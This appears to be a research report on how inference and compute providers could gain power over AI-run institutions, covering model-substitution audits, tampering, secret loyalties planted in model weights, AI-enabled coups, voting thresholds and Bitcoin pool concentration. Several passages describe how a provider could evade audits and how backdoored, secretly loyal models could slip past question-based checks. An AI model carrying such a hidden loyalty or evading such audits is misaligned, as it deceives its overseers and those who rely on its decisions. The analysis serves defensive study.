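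A failed test does not show the cause, which could be compression, a hidden watermark or a programming error. But some endpoints differed from the genuine model as much as an entirely different model would. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the audited companies saw the results before publication.

Later audits track services over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens, the word fragments that make up its answer. Even slight retraining shifts these probabilities. The method found 37 likely changes and costs about 14 cents per endpoint a year. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter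 reveal the probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that doesn't need the probabilities and tested it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Neither method can distinguish a harmless software update from a deliberate downgrade.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' regional restrictions, and audited three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that this evidence does not establish intent, and they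 do not extend the findings to the other 14 services. An institution that buys from a major cloud company has less reason to worry, though Lin and colleagues also found undisclosed substitutions among the ten gateways they studied.

These audits work best when a provider replaces every answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Gao's test did no better than chance when a provider replaced only 20 per cent of answers at random, and that differences in software could make it flag an honest provider.

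Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address both problems. Their method calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

Here *s* is the surprise of each token, *H* is its expected value under the model at that point, *σ*² is its variance, and the sums run over the whole answer. An answer with *z* above 3 is suspicious. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the surprise of all answers together, so the method corrects for this shift before counting the answers that are still suspicious.

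Mei and colleagues, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the method on mixtures of genuine and substitute answers that they had assembled. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 7 per cent of audits. However, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform and giving long answers, the method almost never detected it, even at a 25 per cent substitution rate.

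A provider that wanted to influence decisions, rather than just save money, could evade such audits more easily because it would need to replace only the few answers it cared about. If it replaced one answer in a thousand at random, a sample of 200 would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one, and *API-TAIL* raises an alarm only after at least six suspicious answers. If the provider could recognise the real cases that mattered to it, it could replace only those answers, and a sample of test questions would include none of them. Zhu and colleagues add that a dishonest provider could detect unusual audit questions and send them to the genuine model.

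### Reading confidential deliberations

When a model judges a document, the machine running it normally has to process the document in readable form. The machine's operator can then copy the document and the model's reasoning without the institution noticing, and a gateway that forwards the request can usually do the same. Some chips can shield data from the operator during a computation, but the institution has to buy a service that uses this protection and check that it is in place.

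The contents a provider sees may be valuable. Grant applications describe unpublished research, and parties to an arbitration disclose their finances. GenLayer's encrypted voting does not stop a provider that serves several validators from seeing the answers on which their votes depend. In a betting market, someone who knew how the models were about to settle a question could profit if trading were still open.

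Nobody appears to have documented a provider exploiting an AI-run institution's files in this way, but some providers do keep readable records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover business customers who had arranged for it to keep no records. Such an arrangement reduces the risk, but the customer has to trust the provider to honour it. That trust is hardest to justify with the unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 were run by individuals whose identity they could not verify.

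### Altering inputs, outputs or the model itself

A provider can tamper with a decision at several points. It can add instructions to the request or delete part of the evidence before the model sees it, and it can replace the answer afterwards. If it holds the weights, it can retrain the model to favour someone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the Grok model on the social network X was given altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. If xAI is right about the employees, one person can change what a model tells millions of people without the company's approval. Missing evidence can be as damaging as altered instructions. To test for it, Lin and colleagues gave each model a fact early in a 25-turn conversation, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. Some gateways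 performed worse than expected, which is consistent with their dropping earlier parts of the conversation, perhaps to save money.

A panel gives some protection, because the other validators can outvote a false answer. Repeated dissent by the validators that use one provider would also be a warning sign. However, the foundation can't look for this pattern, because GenLayer keeps suppliers secret.

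Retraining a model is harder to catch than replacing its answers. Re-running a decision from one of Gensyn's receipts would expose a provider that replaced the answer, but it would reproduce any bias in the weights that everyone uses.

A cloud company that runs an institution's open-weight model could make the model secretly loyal, because the company has the weights and can retrain them. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could be dangerous. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them, but that check may disappear if AI systems take over the work. A secret loyalty would let a small group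 control those systems while everyone else believed they served the state. AI systems that help to build their successors could also pass the loyalty on, from one laboratory's models into the armed forces. The paper is mainly concerned with leaders of governments and AI companies, who could do this on a larger scale than a cloud company.

Researchers have demonstrated only parts of this argument. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that secret loyalties can already be trained into open-weight models that escape audits based on questions and answers alone. They also mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This is presumably Grok 4, which users found searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred by itself that it should agree with the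 company. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty under Forethought's definition, because nobody had intended it. There is no public evidence that a provider has planted a loyalty in a commercial service and used it to win decisions, or that anyone has used one to take over a government.

It may also be hard to make a loyalty narrow enough to stay hidden. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models became broadly malicious, and some wrote that AIs should enslave humans. A loyalty that affected a model's behavior this broadly would probably attract attention. But a plotter might not need a strong effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* warns that government offices relying on the same few models could all receive slightly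 slanted advice. Each piece of advice might look reasonable, and only a comparison across thousands of cases would show the slant.

### Earning votes by supplying compute

In the cases so far, a provider gains influence because an institution depends on its machines. On Gonka, a blockchain network that sells inference, providers also get formal votes. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, only the hosts, who contribute the machines, can vote on software upgrades, which models the network offers and the voting rules themselves. The documents that explain these rules come from the project, which has an interest in presenting the network as fair.

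In each epoch, which lasts about a day, hosts run a standard AI workload to prove how much computing capacity they have. The result is the host's weight. One-fifth of the weight counts as votes automatically, and the rest counts in proportion to the coins the host deposits as collateral. A host with a weight of 100 has 20 votes without a deposit, 60 with half the required deposit and 100 with all of it.

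According to Gonka's *Voting on Proposals*, a proposal passes if votes representing at least 25 per cent of all voting power are cast, more than half of the yes and no votes are yes, and no more than 33.4 per cent of the votes cast are vetoes.

Three validators run by the project team, the Genesis Guardians, receive extra power while the network is young. Together they get 0.33334 times everyone else's power, which gives them

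0.33334 / 1.33334 ≈ 25 per cent

of the total. The purpose is to prevent a cheap takeover. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* states that this is not enough to veto a proposal alone, but the voting formula implies otherwise. The veto threshold applies to votes cast, so the Guardians' 25 per cent of total power exceeds it whenever turnout is below about 75 per cent. Turnout can be much lower than that. In October 2026 an upgrade failed without a single vote against it because participation did not reach 25 per cent, according to Gonka's *Announcements* (2026). The extra power ends automatically once the network is large enough, but it was still active when the project last described it.

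The same upgrade passed a few days later. Until then, a host that claimed more computing capacity gained voting power before the network had confirmed the claim. Votes now depend on the capacity that the network confirmed in the previous epoch, so new hosts start with no votes. Gonka calls the new figure a "cap weight", but it does not limit any host's share of the votes. A company with a large fleet of suitable chips could still gain a lot of voting power by connecting them and waiting an epoch.

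Cloud companies could also affect the vote indirectly. A host that rents its machines casts its own votes, but it loses them if it fails the capacity test. A cloud company could therefore remove the votes of hosts it disagreed with by switching off the machines they rent, even if it isn't a member of the network.

### Which of these require a large share?

| What the provider does | Would the institution notice? | Share of inference needed |
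|---|---|---|
| Refuses or rations service | Refusal at once, rationing perhaps not | Large enough that other suppliers cannot quickly replace it |
| Raises prices or changes terms | Yes, in the bill or contract | Depends on the cost of switching |
| Serves a weaker model | Often only through an audit | One request to affect one answer, a large share to lower quality overall |
| Reads deliberations | No | One request |
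| Alters a request or answer | Seldom | One request for one vote, most of a panel to decide its result |
| Plants a loyalty in the weights | Probably not | None, if others adopt the altered model |
| Votes with its compute | Yes, on a public ledger | Large |

A cap on each provider's share would be most useful against refusal, high prices and formal voting power, since all of these depend on how much of the work a provider does. It would also limit how many decisions one provider could read or tamper with, but it would not protect the decisions that still pass through that provider's machines.

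A panel of validators can make confidentiality worse. Suppose five validators each pick a provider independently, and each picks a particular provider with probability *s*, its share of the business. That provider sees a grant application if at least one validator picks the provider, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)⁵. With a 20 per cent share, the provider sees about 67 per cent of applications. A cap of 10 per cent would reduce this to 41 per cent, but doubling the panel to ten validators would bring it back to 65 per cent.

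## How large a share gives a provider control?

The share of inference that gives a provider control depends on how the institution turns its models' answers into a decision. Just over a third is enough to block a vote that needs a two-thirds majority, and just over half is enough to decide a simple majority vote. If the institution draws its panels of models at random, a provider with a fifth of the inference will occasionally hold a majority on a panel and decide the case. In a market with little spare capacity, a provider with even a tenth can cause a shortage by withholding it.

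The calculations below assume the worst case, that a provider controls every vote its machines compute. There is little evidence of such tampering so far.

### Votes that need a two-thirds majority

Many blockchains accept a new entry only if more than two thirds of the voters agree. One of them, the Internet Computer, divides its machines into groups that vote separately. Most groups have 13 members, according to the forum thread *Security of Subnet with 13 Nodes*, so a decision needs nine votes. Five members can block any decision by staying silent, because only eight remain. The group then stays stuck until people intervene. According to Internet Computer's *Fault Tolerance*, someone prepares a restart file by hand and holders of the network's currency vote on whether to use it.

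Worse, five dishonest members can also get the group to certify two incompatible records. Suppose the eight honest members split four to four between two conflicting entries, perhaps because messages reached them in a different order. If the five vote for both entries, each entry gets 4 + 5 = 9 votes, which is enough to certify it. Honest members may vote this way because both entries can look valid to the members who see them first. One participant in the thread *Threshold ECDSA Signatures* doubted that five could ever do this, since the honest eight would refuse to sign a false record. Four dishonest members could not do it, because any two sets of nine votes from 13 members overlap by at least 9 + 9 − 13 = 5 members, so at least one honest member would have to vote for both entries.

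If a group of *n* members needs *q* votes to make a decision, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can block a decision, and 2*q* − *n* can certify two conflicting decisions if the honest members split evenly between them.

| Votes required, out of 13 | Members needed to block | Members needed to certify a conflict | Members needed to decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 11 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

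A stricter voting rule protects better against false decisions but makes the institution easier to stall. Requiring nine votes out of 13 protects equally against both.

The one-third limit also depends on the network. Nayak (2022), in *Consensus by Dfinity*, compares two Dfinity protocols. The group can tolerate just under half of its members being dishonest if messages always arrive within a known time, but only just under a third if messages may be delayed. A foundation that collects and counts its panel's votes itself would notice a double vote, so it would mainly need to worry about blocking and outright majorities.

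Ethereum, a blockchain that weights votes by the size of each voter's deposit, has similar thresholds. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, an attacker with a third of the deposits can stop the network from making entries final, and one with 34 per cent could make two conflicting histories final. As with the 13-member group, each history would get the attacker's 34 per cent plus half of the remaining 66, which makes 67 per cent. An attacker with more than half can keep chosen transactions out, and one with two thirds can rewrite past entries.

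However, these attacks are expensive. Ethereum gradually drains the deposits of absent voters until they hold less than a third of the total stake and the others can resume finalising blocks, and an attacker who finalised two conflicting histories would lose its whole deposit. But a cloud company that runs other people's validators has no deposit to lose. GenLayer can confiscate part of a validator's deposit for supporting a fraudulent transaction, but the penalty falls on the validator and the people who deposited tokens with it, even if the validator's compute provider is at fault.

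It also matters whether the institution counts machines or owners. A participant in *Threshold ECDSA Signatures* found that 19 independent operators ran the 28 machines of one Internet Computer group. Ten dishonest machines can break a group of that size, and the five largest operators must have owned at least ten between them.

### Votes with different weights

If votes carry different weights, a provider's power can be much larger than its share. *Weighted voting doesn't work* was the title of a 1965 article by the lawyer John Banzhaf, which *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) cites. The measure now named after him counts how often each voter is decisive. A voter has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. If voter *i* has *η*ᵢ swings, its Banzhaf index is

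*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ).

Suppose one provider has 40 per cent of the votes, four others have 15 per cent each, and a decision needs more than half.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Number of such coalitions | Swings of the largest provider | Swings of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and one other | 55% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest and two others | 70% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest and three others | 85% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
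| All five | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The four others | 60% | 1 | – | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | 14 | 8 |

The largest provider has 14 of the 22 swings, or about 64 per cent of the power. Each of the others has two, or about 9 per cent.

If the largest provider's share falls to 30 per cent and the other four have 17.5 each, its advantage disappears. Any three of the five now have a majority, and no two do. Each provider has six of the 30 swings, so all five hold equal power. The largest provider has an advantage only when its share is above one third, because it then needs one partner for a majority instead of two. A cap of 30 per cent would therefore remove its advantage in this institution, but a cap of 35 would not.

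A provider's control also depends on how the other votes are distributed. If the provider with 40 per cent faces sixty others with 1 per cent each, it has more than 99.99 per cent of the swings, because the sixty usually split fairly evenly and the large provider's vote then decides the outcome. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, notes that the index of a single large voter approaches 1 as the number of small voters grows. Adding many tiny providers could therefore make the largest one more powerful unless its own share also falls.

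The Banzhaf index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, as if every voter tossed a coin. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) states this assumption. AI models that judge the same evidence will agree on most easy cases, so no single provider's vote decides them. The index is therefore a better guide to contested cases than to the whole caseload. It also doesn't account for the small providers, who might coordinate against the large one.

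### Panels drawn at random

An institution that handles many cases may draw a new panel for each. GenLayer draws five validators per case by default, according to its *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*. Sun and Yu explain in *Heavy-coin Committee Selection for the Decentralized Era* that most blockchains fill each seat independently, with chances proportional to deposits, so the same party can win several seats.

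If a provider's validators fill each seat with probability *s*, the chance that it wins at least five of nine seats is

*P* = Σ C(9, *k*) *s*ᵏ (1 − *s*)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to 9.

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats from nine. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) describes the same binomial method for blockchain committees. The table gives the chance of a majority for three panel sizes.

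| Provider's share | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 17.4% |

A provider with a 20 per cent share has a majority on about 2 per cent of nine-seat panels, but the chance that it captures at least one of 100 panels is 1 − (1 − 0.0196)¹⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. The provider cannot choose which cases it will control, so the harm depends on whether it cares about the ones it gets. A few captured panels are a greater danger to a market that settles large bets than to a foundation that awards many small grants.

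Larger panels reduce the risk of capture, but very low risks require very large panels. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates how many members a committee needs if an attacker controls 25 per cent of the network and the chance of capture must stay below about one in a million. The committee needs 80 members if it can tolerate attackers up to half its size, and more than 600 if it can tolerate only a third. Those numbers may be acceptable when each member repeats a small calculation, but they would require a lot of compute when each member has to run a language model.

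Limiting the seats one provider can hold on each panel is much more effective than limiting its average share. If no provider may run more than four of nine seats, none can capture a panel alone. If the limit is two seats, at least three providers would have to collude to win a majority. A 10 per cent limit on average share still leaves an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 100 panels is captured, and about a 59 per cent chance with 1,000 panels. However, to enforce a seat limit, the institution must know which provider each validator uses before it fills the seats, and GenLayer currently keeps this secret.

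GenLayer also shows why a cap should count chances of selection rather than deposits. A validator's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its deposits, with the validator's own money weighted at 0.6 and other people's at 0.4. The square root is meant to restrain large validators, since doubling a deposit raises the chance of selection by only about 41 per cent. Suppose one validator has 40 per cent of the deposits and four others have 15 per cent each, all of it their own money. A compute provider that serves the four smaller validators accounts for 60 per cent of the deposits but 71 per cent of the selection chances.

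Appeals can correct a captured panel. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, an appeal adds new validators to the original ones, and the number doubles with each round. A provider with a 20 per cent share has a majority on a five-seat panel in 5.8 per cent of cases. If an appeal expands the panel to ten, the provider has a majority both before and after the appeal in only about 0.5 per cent of cases. But someone has to suspect the result and risk a deposit to appeal, which is less likely when the decision looks reasonable or the case is small.

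### Markets with little spare capacity

A provider that has no votes can still gain leverage if the other providers could not replace it. Economists call such a provider a pivotal supplier. The residual supply index measures how well the market could manage without a particular provider:

index = (total capacity − the provider's capacity) / total demand.

If the index is below 1, the provider is pivotal. With a total capacity of 100 and demand of 85, any provider with a capacity of more than 15 is pivotal. The critical share is the market's spare capacity, so it falls as demand rises. If demand rises to 95, a provider with 6 per cent of capacity is pivotal.

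The index comes from electricity markets. In *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, Sheffrin (2002) calculated it for California, where she worked for the grid operator. In the peak hour of 2001, demand was 45,197 megawatts and supply was 47,155. The largest supplier had 3,683 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the total, but the index was (47,155 − 3,683) / 45,197 = 0.96, so California could not have met its demand without that supplier. Sheffrin argues that market shares and the HHI don't reveal this danger because they leave out demand. She found that prices in the summer of 2000 tended to rise further above costs when the index was low.

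Several providers can also be pivotal together. In the market with a capacity of 100 and demand of 85, losing one provider with 10 per cent of capacity leaves an index of 1.06, but losing two leaves 0.94. Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack (2002) argue in *Pivotal Oligopoly in Electricity Markets* that prices can remain well above costs when two to four firms are jointly pivotal. California's grid operator, CAISO, has therefore also calculated the index without several of the largest suppliers, as described in its *Analysis of Structural System-Level*. For the same reason, Sheffrin suggested a safety margin that would keep the index above 1.1 in at least 95 per cent of hours, although she offered the numbers only for discussion. In the example, an index of 1.1 would limit each provider to 6.5 per cent of capacity.

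*What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?* (Arnedillo, 2011) argues that the index's apparent success in predicting prices may come from modelling errors. Regulators still use it, and Colombia adopted a revised method in 2023, according to *Study of offer dynamics in the Colombian electricity market* (2026).

Providers probably have less leverage in inference than in electricity. A power grid must balance supply and demand every second, while an institution can usually wait a few hours to process a grant application. A small institution can also outbid other customers for the little capacity it needs, but only from providers that run suitable models and will accept it as a customer. It should therefore calculate the index for the providers available to it.

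Suppose a foundation needs 1,000 answers a day and has reserved 300 from each of four providers. If any one of them stops serving it, 900 remain, so the index is 0.9 and all four are pivotal. Reserving 300 from a fifth provider raises the index to 1.2, and none is pivotal. Each provider's share falls only from 25 to 20 per cent. Most of the added protection comes from spare capacity, which a rule about shares alone would not require.

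### Races between computers

Computing power has a more direct influence on proof-of-work blockchains such as Bitcoin. Miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions. A miner with 40 per cent of the computing power wins about 40 per cent of the races. To reverse a payment, an attacker secretly builds a version of the ledger without it and publishes that version once it is longer than the public one. To guard against this, recipients wait for several confirmations (blocks added to the public ledger) before they treat a payment as final.

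In July 2014, after the mining pool GHash had promised to stay below 40 per cent, the developer Mark Friedenbach calculated in *Mining Hashrate Caps* that a miner with 40 per cent would still have about a 50 per cent chance of reversing a payment after six confirmations. The chance fell to 31 per cent after 12 confirmations and 18 per cent after 19.

His figures follow from a standard formula. If the attacker has a share *q*, the honest miners have *p* = 1 − *q* and the recipient waits for *z* confirmations, the probability of a reversal is

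1 − Σ (*λ*ᵏ e^(−*λ*) / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*)), summed from *k* = 0 to *z*, with *λ* = *zq*/*p*.

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has found *k* blocks by the time the honest miners have found *z*. The term (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*) is the chance that the attacker later makes up the difference. For six confirmations, the formula puts the attacker's chance of success at about 0.02 per cent with a 10 per cent share of the computing power, 1.4 per cent with 20 per cent, 13 per cent with 30 per cent and 50 per cent with 40 per cent. With more than half of the computing power, the attacker eventually succeeds however long the recipient waits.

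None of the AI-run institutions described above decides cases by such a race. The example is still useful because it shows that a provider may have a good chance of success with a share well below 50 per cent, the point where people often assume danger begins.

### Different providers, similar mistakes

Even if no provider has a large share, a panel whose validators all use one model is no more reliable than a single validator, as in the earlier jury example. Different models also share many errors.

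*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

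Correlation reduces the benefit of extra votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes on a panel of *n* models, each right with probability *p*, as

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*,

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. A panel of independent voters would have the same variance if it had only

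*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

members. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree,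 so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among models from different developers as among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but this mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. An institution may therefore have to choose between a more independent panel and a more accurate one.

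Tasks closer to those of AI courts and betting markets give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, though an institution may not know in advance which model is best. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

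Correlation also affects how many seats a dishonest provider needs. Suppose a panel of nine models answers yes-or-no questions, each honest model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the provider always votes for the wrong answer. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Seats the provider controls | Honest models err independently | Honest models always agree with one another |
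|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 66% | 80% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

If the honest models err independently, a provider can win votes without a majority of seats, because it needs only a few of them to be wrong. With three seats, it already makes the panel less reliable than one honest model. If the honest models always agree, they outvote the provider until it has five seats, but the panel is never more accurate than one of them. Real panels fall between these cases, so using varied models improves accuracy but also makes a low limit on each provider's seats more important.

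An institution could not rely on a rise in correlation to reveal the tampering. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

The table below gives the cap that each rule implies, assuming that providers do not collude. A cap on compute providers does not limit the share of decisions that depend on one model, so that share needs a separate limit.

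| Decision rule or market | Critical share | Implied cap on one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote | More than 1/3 to block, more than 2/3 to decide | Below 1/3, or four seats of 13 |
| Simple majority, equal votes | More than 1/2 to decide, less if honest models err | Two seats of nine, if honest models are right 80% of the time and err independently |
| Weighted majority, one large provider and four equal ones | 1/3 for disproportionate power, 1/2 for full control | Below 1/3 |
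| Random nine-seat panels, simple majority | No threshold: 2% of panels at a 20% share, 27% at 40% | Four seats on every panel, whatever the average share |
| Market for capacity | The market's spare capacity, e.g. 15% when demand is 85% of capacity | Below the spare capacity at the busiest time |
| Proof of work, six confirmations | No threshold below 1/2: 1.4% chance of reversal at a 20% share, 50% at 40% | About 20% if a 1.4% risk is acceptable |

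## Why did earlier decentralised networks concentrate, and what followed?

The critical shares worked out above matter only if a provider can reach them. Bitcoin, email and several large blockchains all began with open rules that let anyone take part on equal terms. In each, most of the activity passed to a few large intermediaries because people chose the steadier income, reduced trouble or cheaper machines they offered. Some of these intermediaries later used their position against the network, while others apparently did not. Comparing them helps show what restrains a dominant party.

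### Steadier income: Bitcoin's mining pools

Bitcoin's miners together win a block about once every ten minutes, so a small miner almost never wins. Solo Satoshi, which writes guides for hobby miners, gives the example of a small device that makes 1.2 trillion guesses a second, or about 0.00000012 per cent of the network's total. At the network's size in early October 2026, such a device would win a block about once in 15,000 years.

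Larger miners have a milder form of the same problem. A miner with one ten-thousandth of the network's computing power wins about five blocks a year on average, but earns nothing in nearly two thirds of all months and still has to pay for electricity. Miners therefore combine their machines in a pool and share the rewards. If a pool wins *N* blocks in an average month, its monthly income typically varies by about 1/√*N*, which is 9 per cent for a pool with 3 per cent of the network and 3 per cent for a pool with 30 per cent.

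A miner gains a lot by joining any pool, but only a little more by choosing a very large one. Smoother income therefore explains why solo mining nearly disappeared, but doesn't fully explain why two pools grew so large. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* dates pooled mining to 2011 and points to commercial ties. AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines, and is the default pool for many of Bitmain's partners. Foundry has close relationships with North American mining companies. Many pools also now pay miners a fixed amount for their work, whether or not the pool wins a block, which presumably favours pools with enough reserves to cover runs of bad luck. Independent miners had found 41 blocks in 2026 by 28 November (EconoTimes, *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026*, 2026), fewer than one in a thousand of all blocks mined.

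Most pools also choose the transactions in the blocks their miners work on. The pool's server assembles a template, which is a candidate block filled with transactions, and sends each miner a job based on it. The miner's machine tries numbers in search of a winning one, and sends back near misses to prove that it is working. Miners using Stratum, the usual protocol, cannot inspect the block's transactions or add any, as *Block Prototypes* explains in the documentation for Dash, another cryptocurrency. A pool with a quarter of the network's computing power therefore decides the contents of about a quarter of all blocks, although other people own most of the machines. A few pools let miners build their own templates. The largest of these, Ocean, had less than 1 per cent of the network in April 2025 and about 3 per cent in October 2026.

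### Pools behind other pools

Bitcoin mining pools usually sign the blocks they win, and most statistics rely on these signatures. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025), by a pseudonymous developer who monitors the network, shows that the signatures understate concentration. Several smaller pools appear to pass AntPool's jobs to their miners under their own names. When b10c counted these pools as part of AntPool, six pools had mined 96 to 99 per cent of blocks over the previous two years. In May 2017, when mining was least concentrated, the six largest pools had less than 65 per cent.

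The blocks themselves don't reveal this arrangement, so b10c looked at the jobs that pools send out. A job contains a short list of numbers called Merkle branches, which summarise the transactions in the template. The first branch covers one transaction, the second covers two, the third four, and so on. If a branch is identical in two pools' jobs, both templates contain the same transactions in the same order at that point. Because the later branches cover far more transactions, b10c gave them more weight. For lists of length *l*, the similarity score is

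Σ (1/2)^(1 + *l* − *i*), summed over every position *i* at which the branches match.

The last branch counts for half, and each earlier branch counts for half as much as the one after it. Two jobs that share the first seven of ten branches therefore score only about 12.5 per cent.

*Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) analysed 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations, recorded between June and September 2024. Two pools that probably ran ordinary, separate software had a similarity score of 1 per cent. AntPool scored 99 per cent with Poolin and 98 per cent with BTC.com. Braiins and AntPool scored 32 per cent, perhaps because they used separate but connected computers.

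Some of the pools also made the same mistakes at the same time. On 6 December 2024, AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool all sent out mining jobs that would have paid the winner 3.28460944 bitcoin, when the rules allowed only 3.125. Braiins and Ultimus sent jobs with a nearly identical error. In March 2025, the same five pools spent about 35 seconds working on a block that the network would have rejected. In *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, b10c (2025) blames a bug rather than an attack and concludes that one entity operates all five pools.

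That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the template evidence, which b10c had earlier said did not prove common control. F2Pool is a reason for caution, because its templates look nothing like AntPool's even though the two pools' mining rewards have been combined in a single transaction, which suggests a financial link. The group may also have changed. When two competing blocks appeared in August 2026, its members did not all build on the same one, and b10c (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, suspects that Poolin was building its templates on a different computer from AntPool's.

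The table uses one week of blocks from early October 2026, as counted by Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. Luxor, which owns Hashrate Index, also runs a mining pool. The right-hand column combines AntPool's share with those of its assumed partners, as listed in mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends*. The list includes Luxor.

| | By the name on the block | With AntPool's assumed partners included |
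|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 21.0% | 31.8% |
| F2Pool | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| SecPool | 4.2% | counted with AntPool |
| MARA Pool | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Six largest together | 85% | 95% |
| HHI | about 1,620 | about 2,150 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 3 | 2 |

When pools are counted by name, no two together have a majority. But if the assumed partners do take their templates from AntPool, then AntPool and Foundry together would control more than half of all blocks. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by a seller of mining equipment, put the HHI at 1,491 in June 2026 and described mining as unconcentrated, but it also counts pools by name.

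### Convenience: email and Mastodon

Anyone can run an email server using the same protocols as Gmail, but few people do. An account with a large provider is free, takes a minute to open and often comes with a phone or a job. The owner of a private server has to maintain it, keep out spam and get legitimate messages past the large providers' spam filters. The large providers also receive more spam and can use it to improve their filters, which gives users another reason to choose them.

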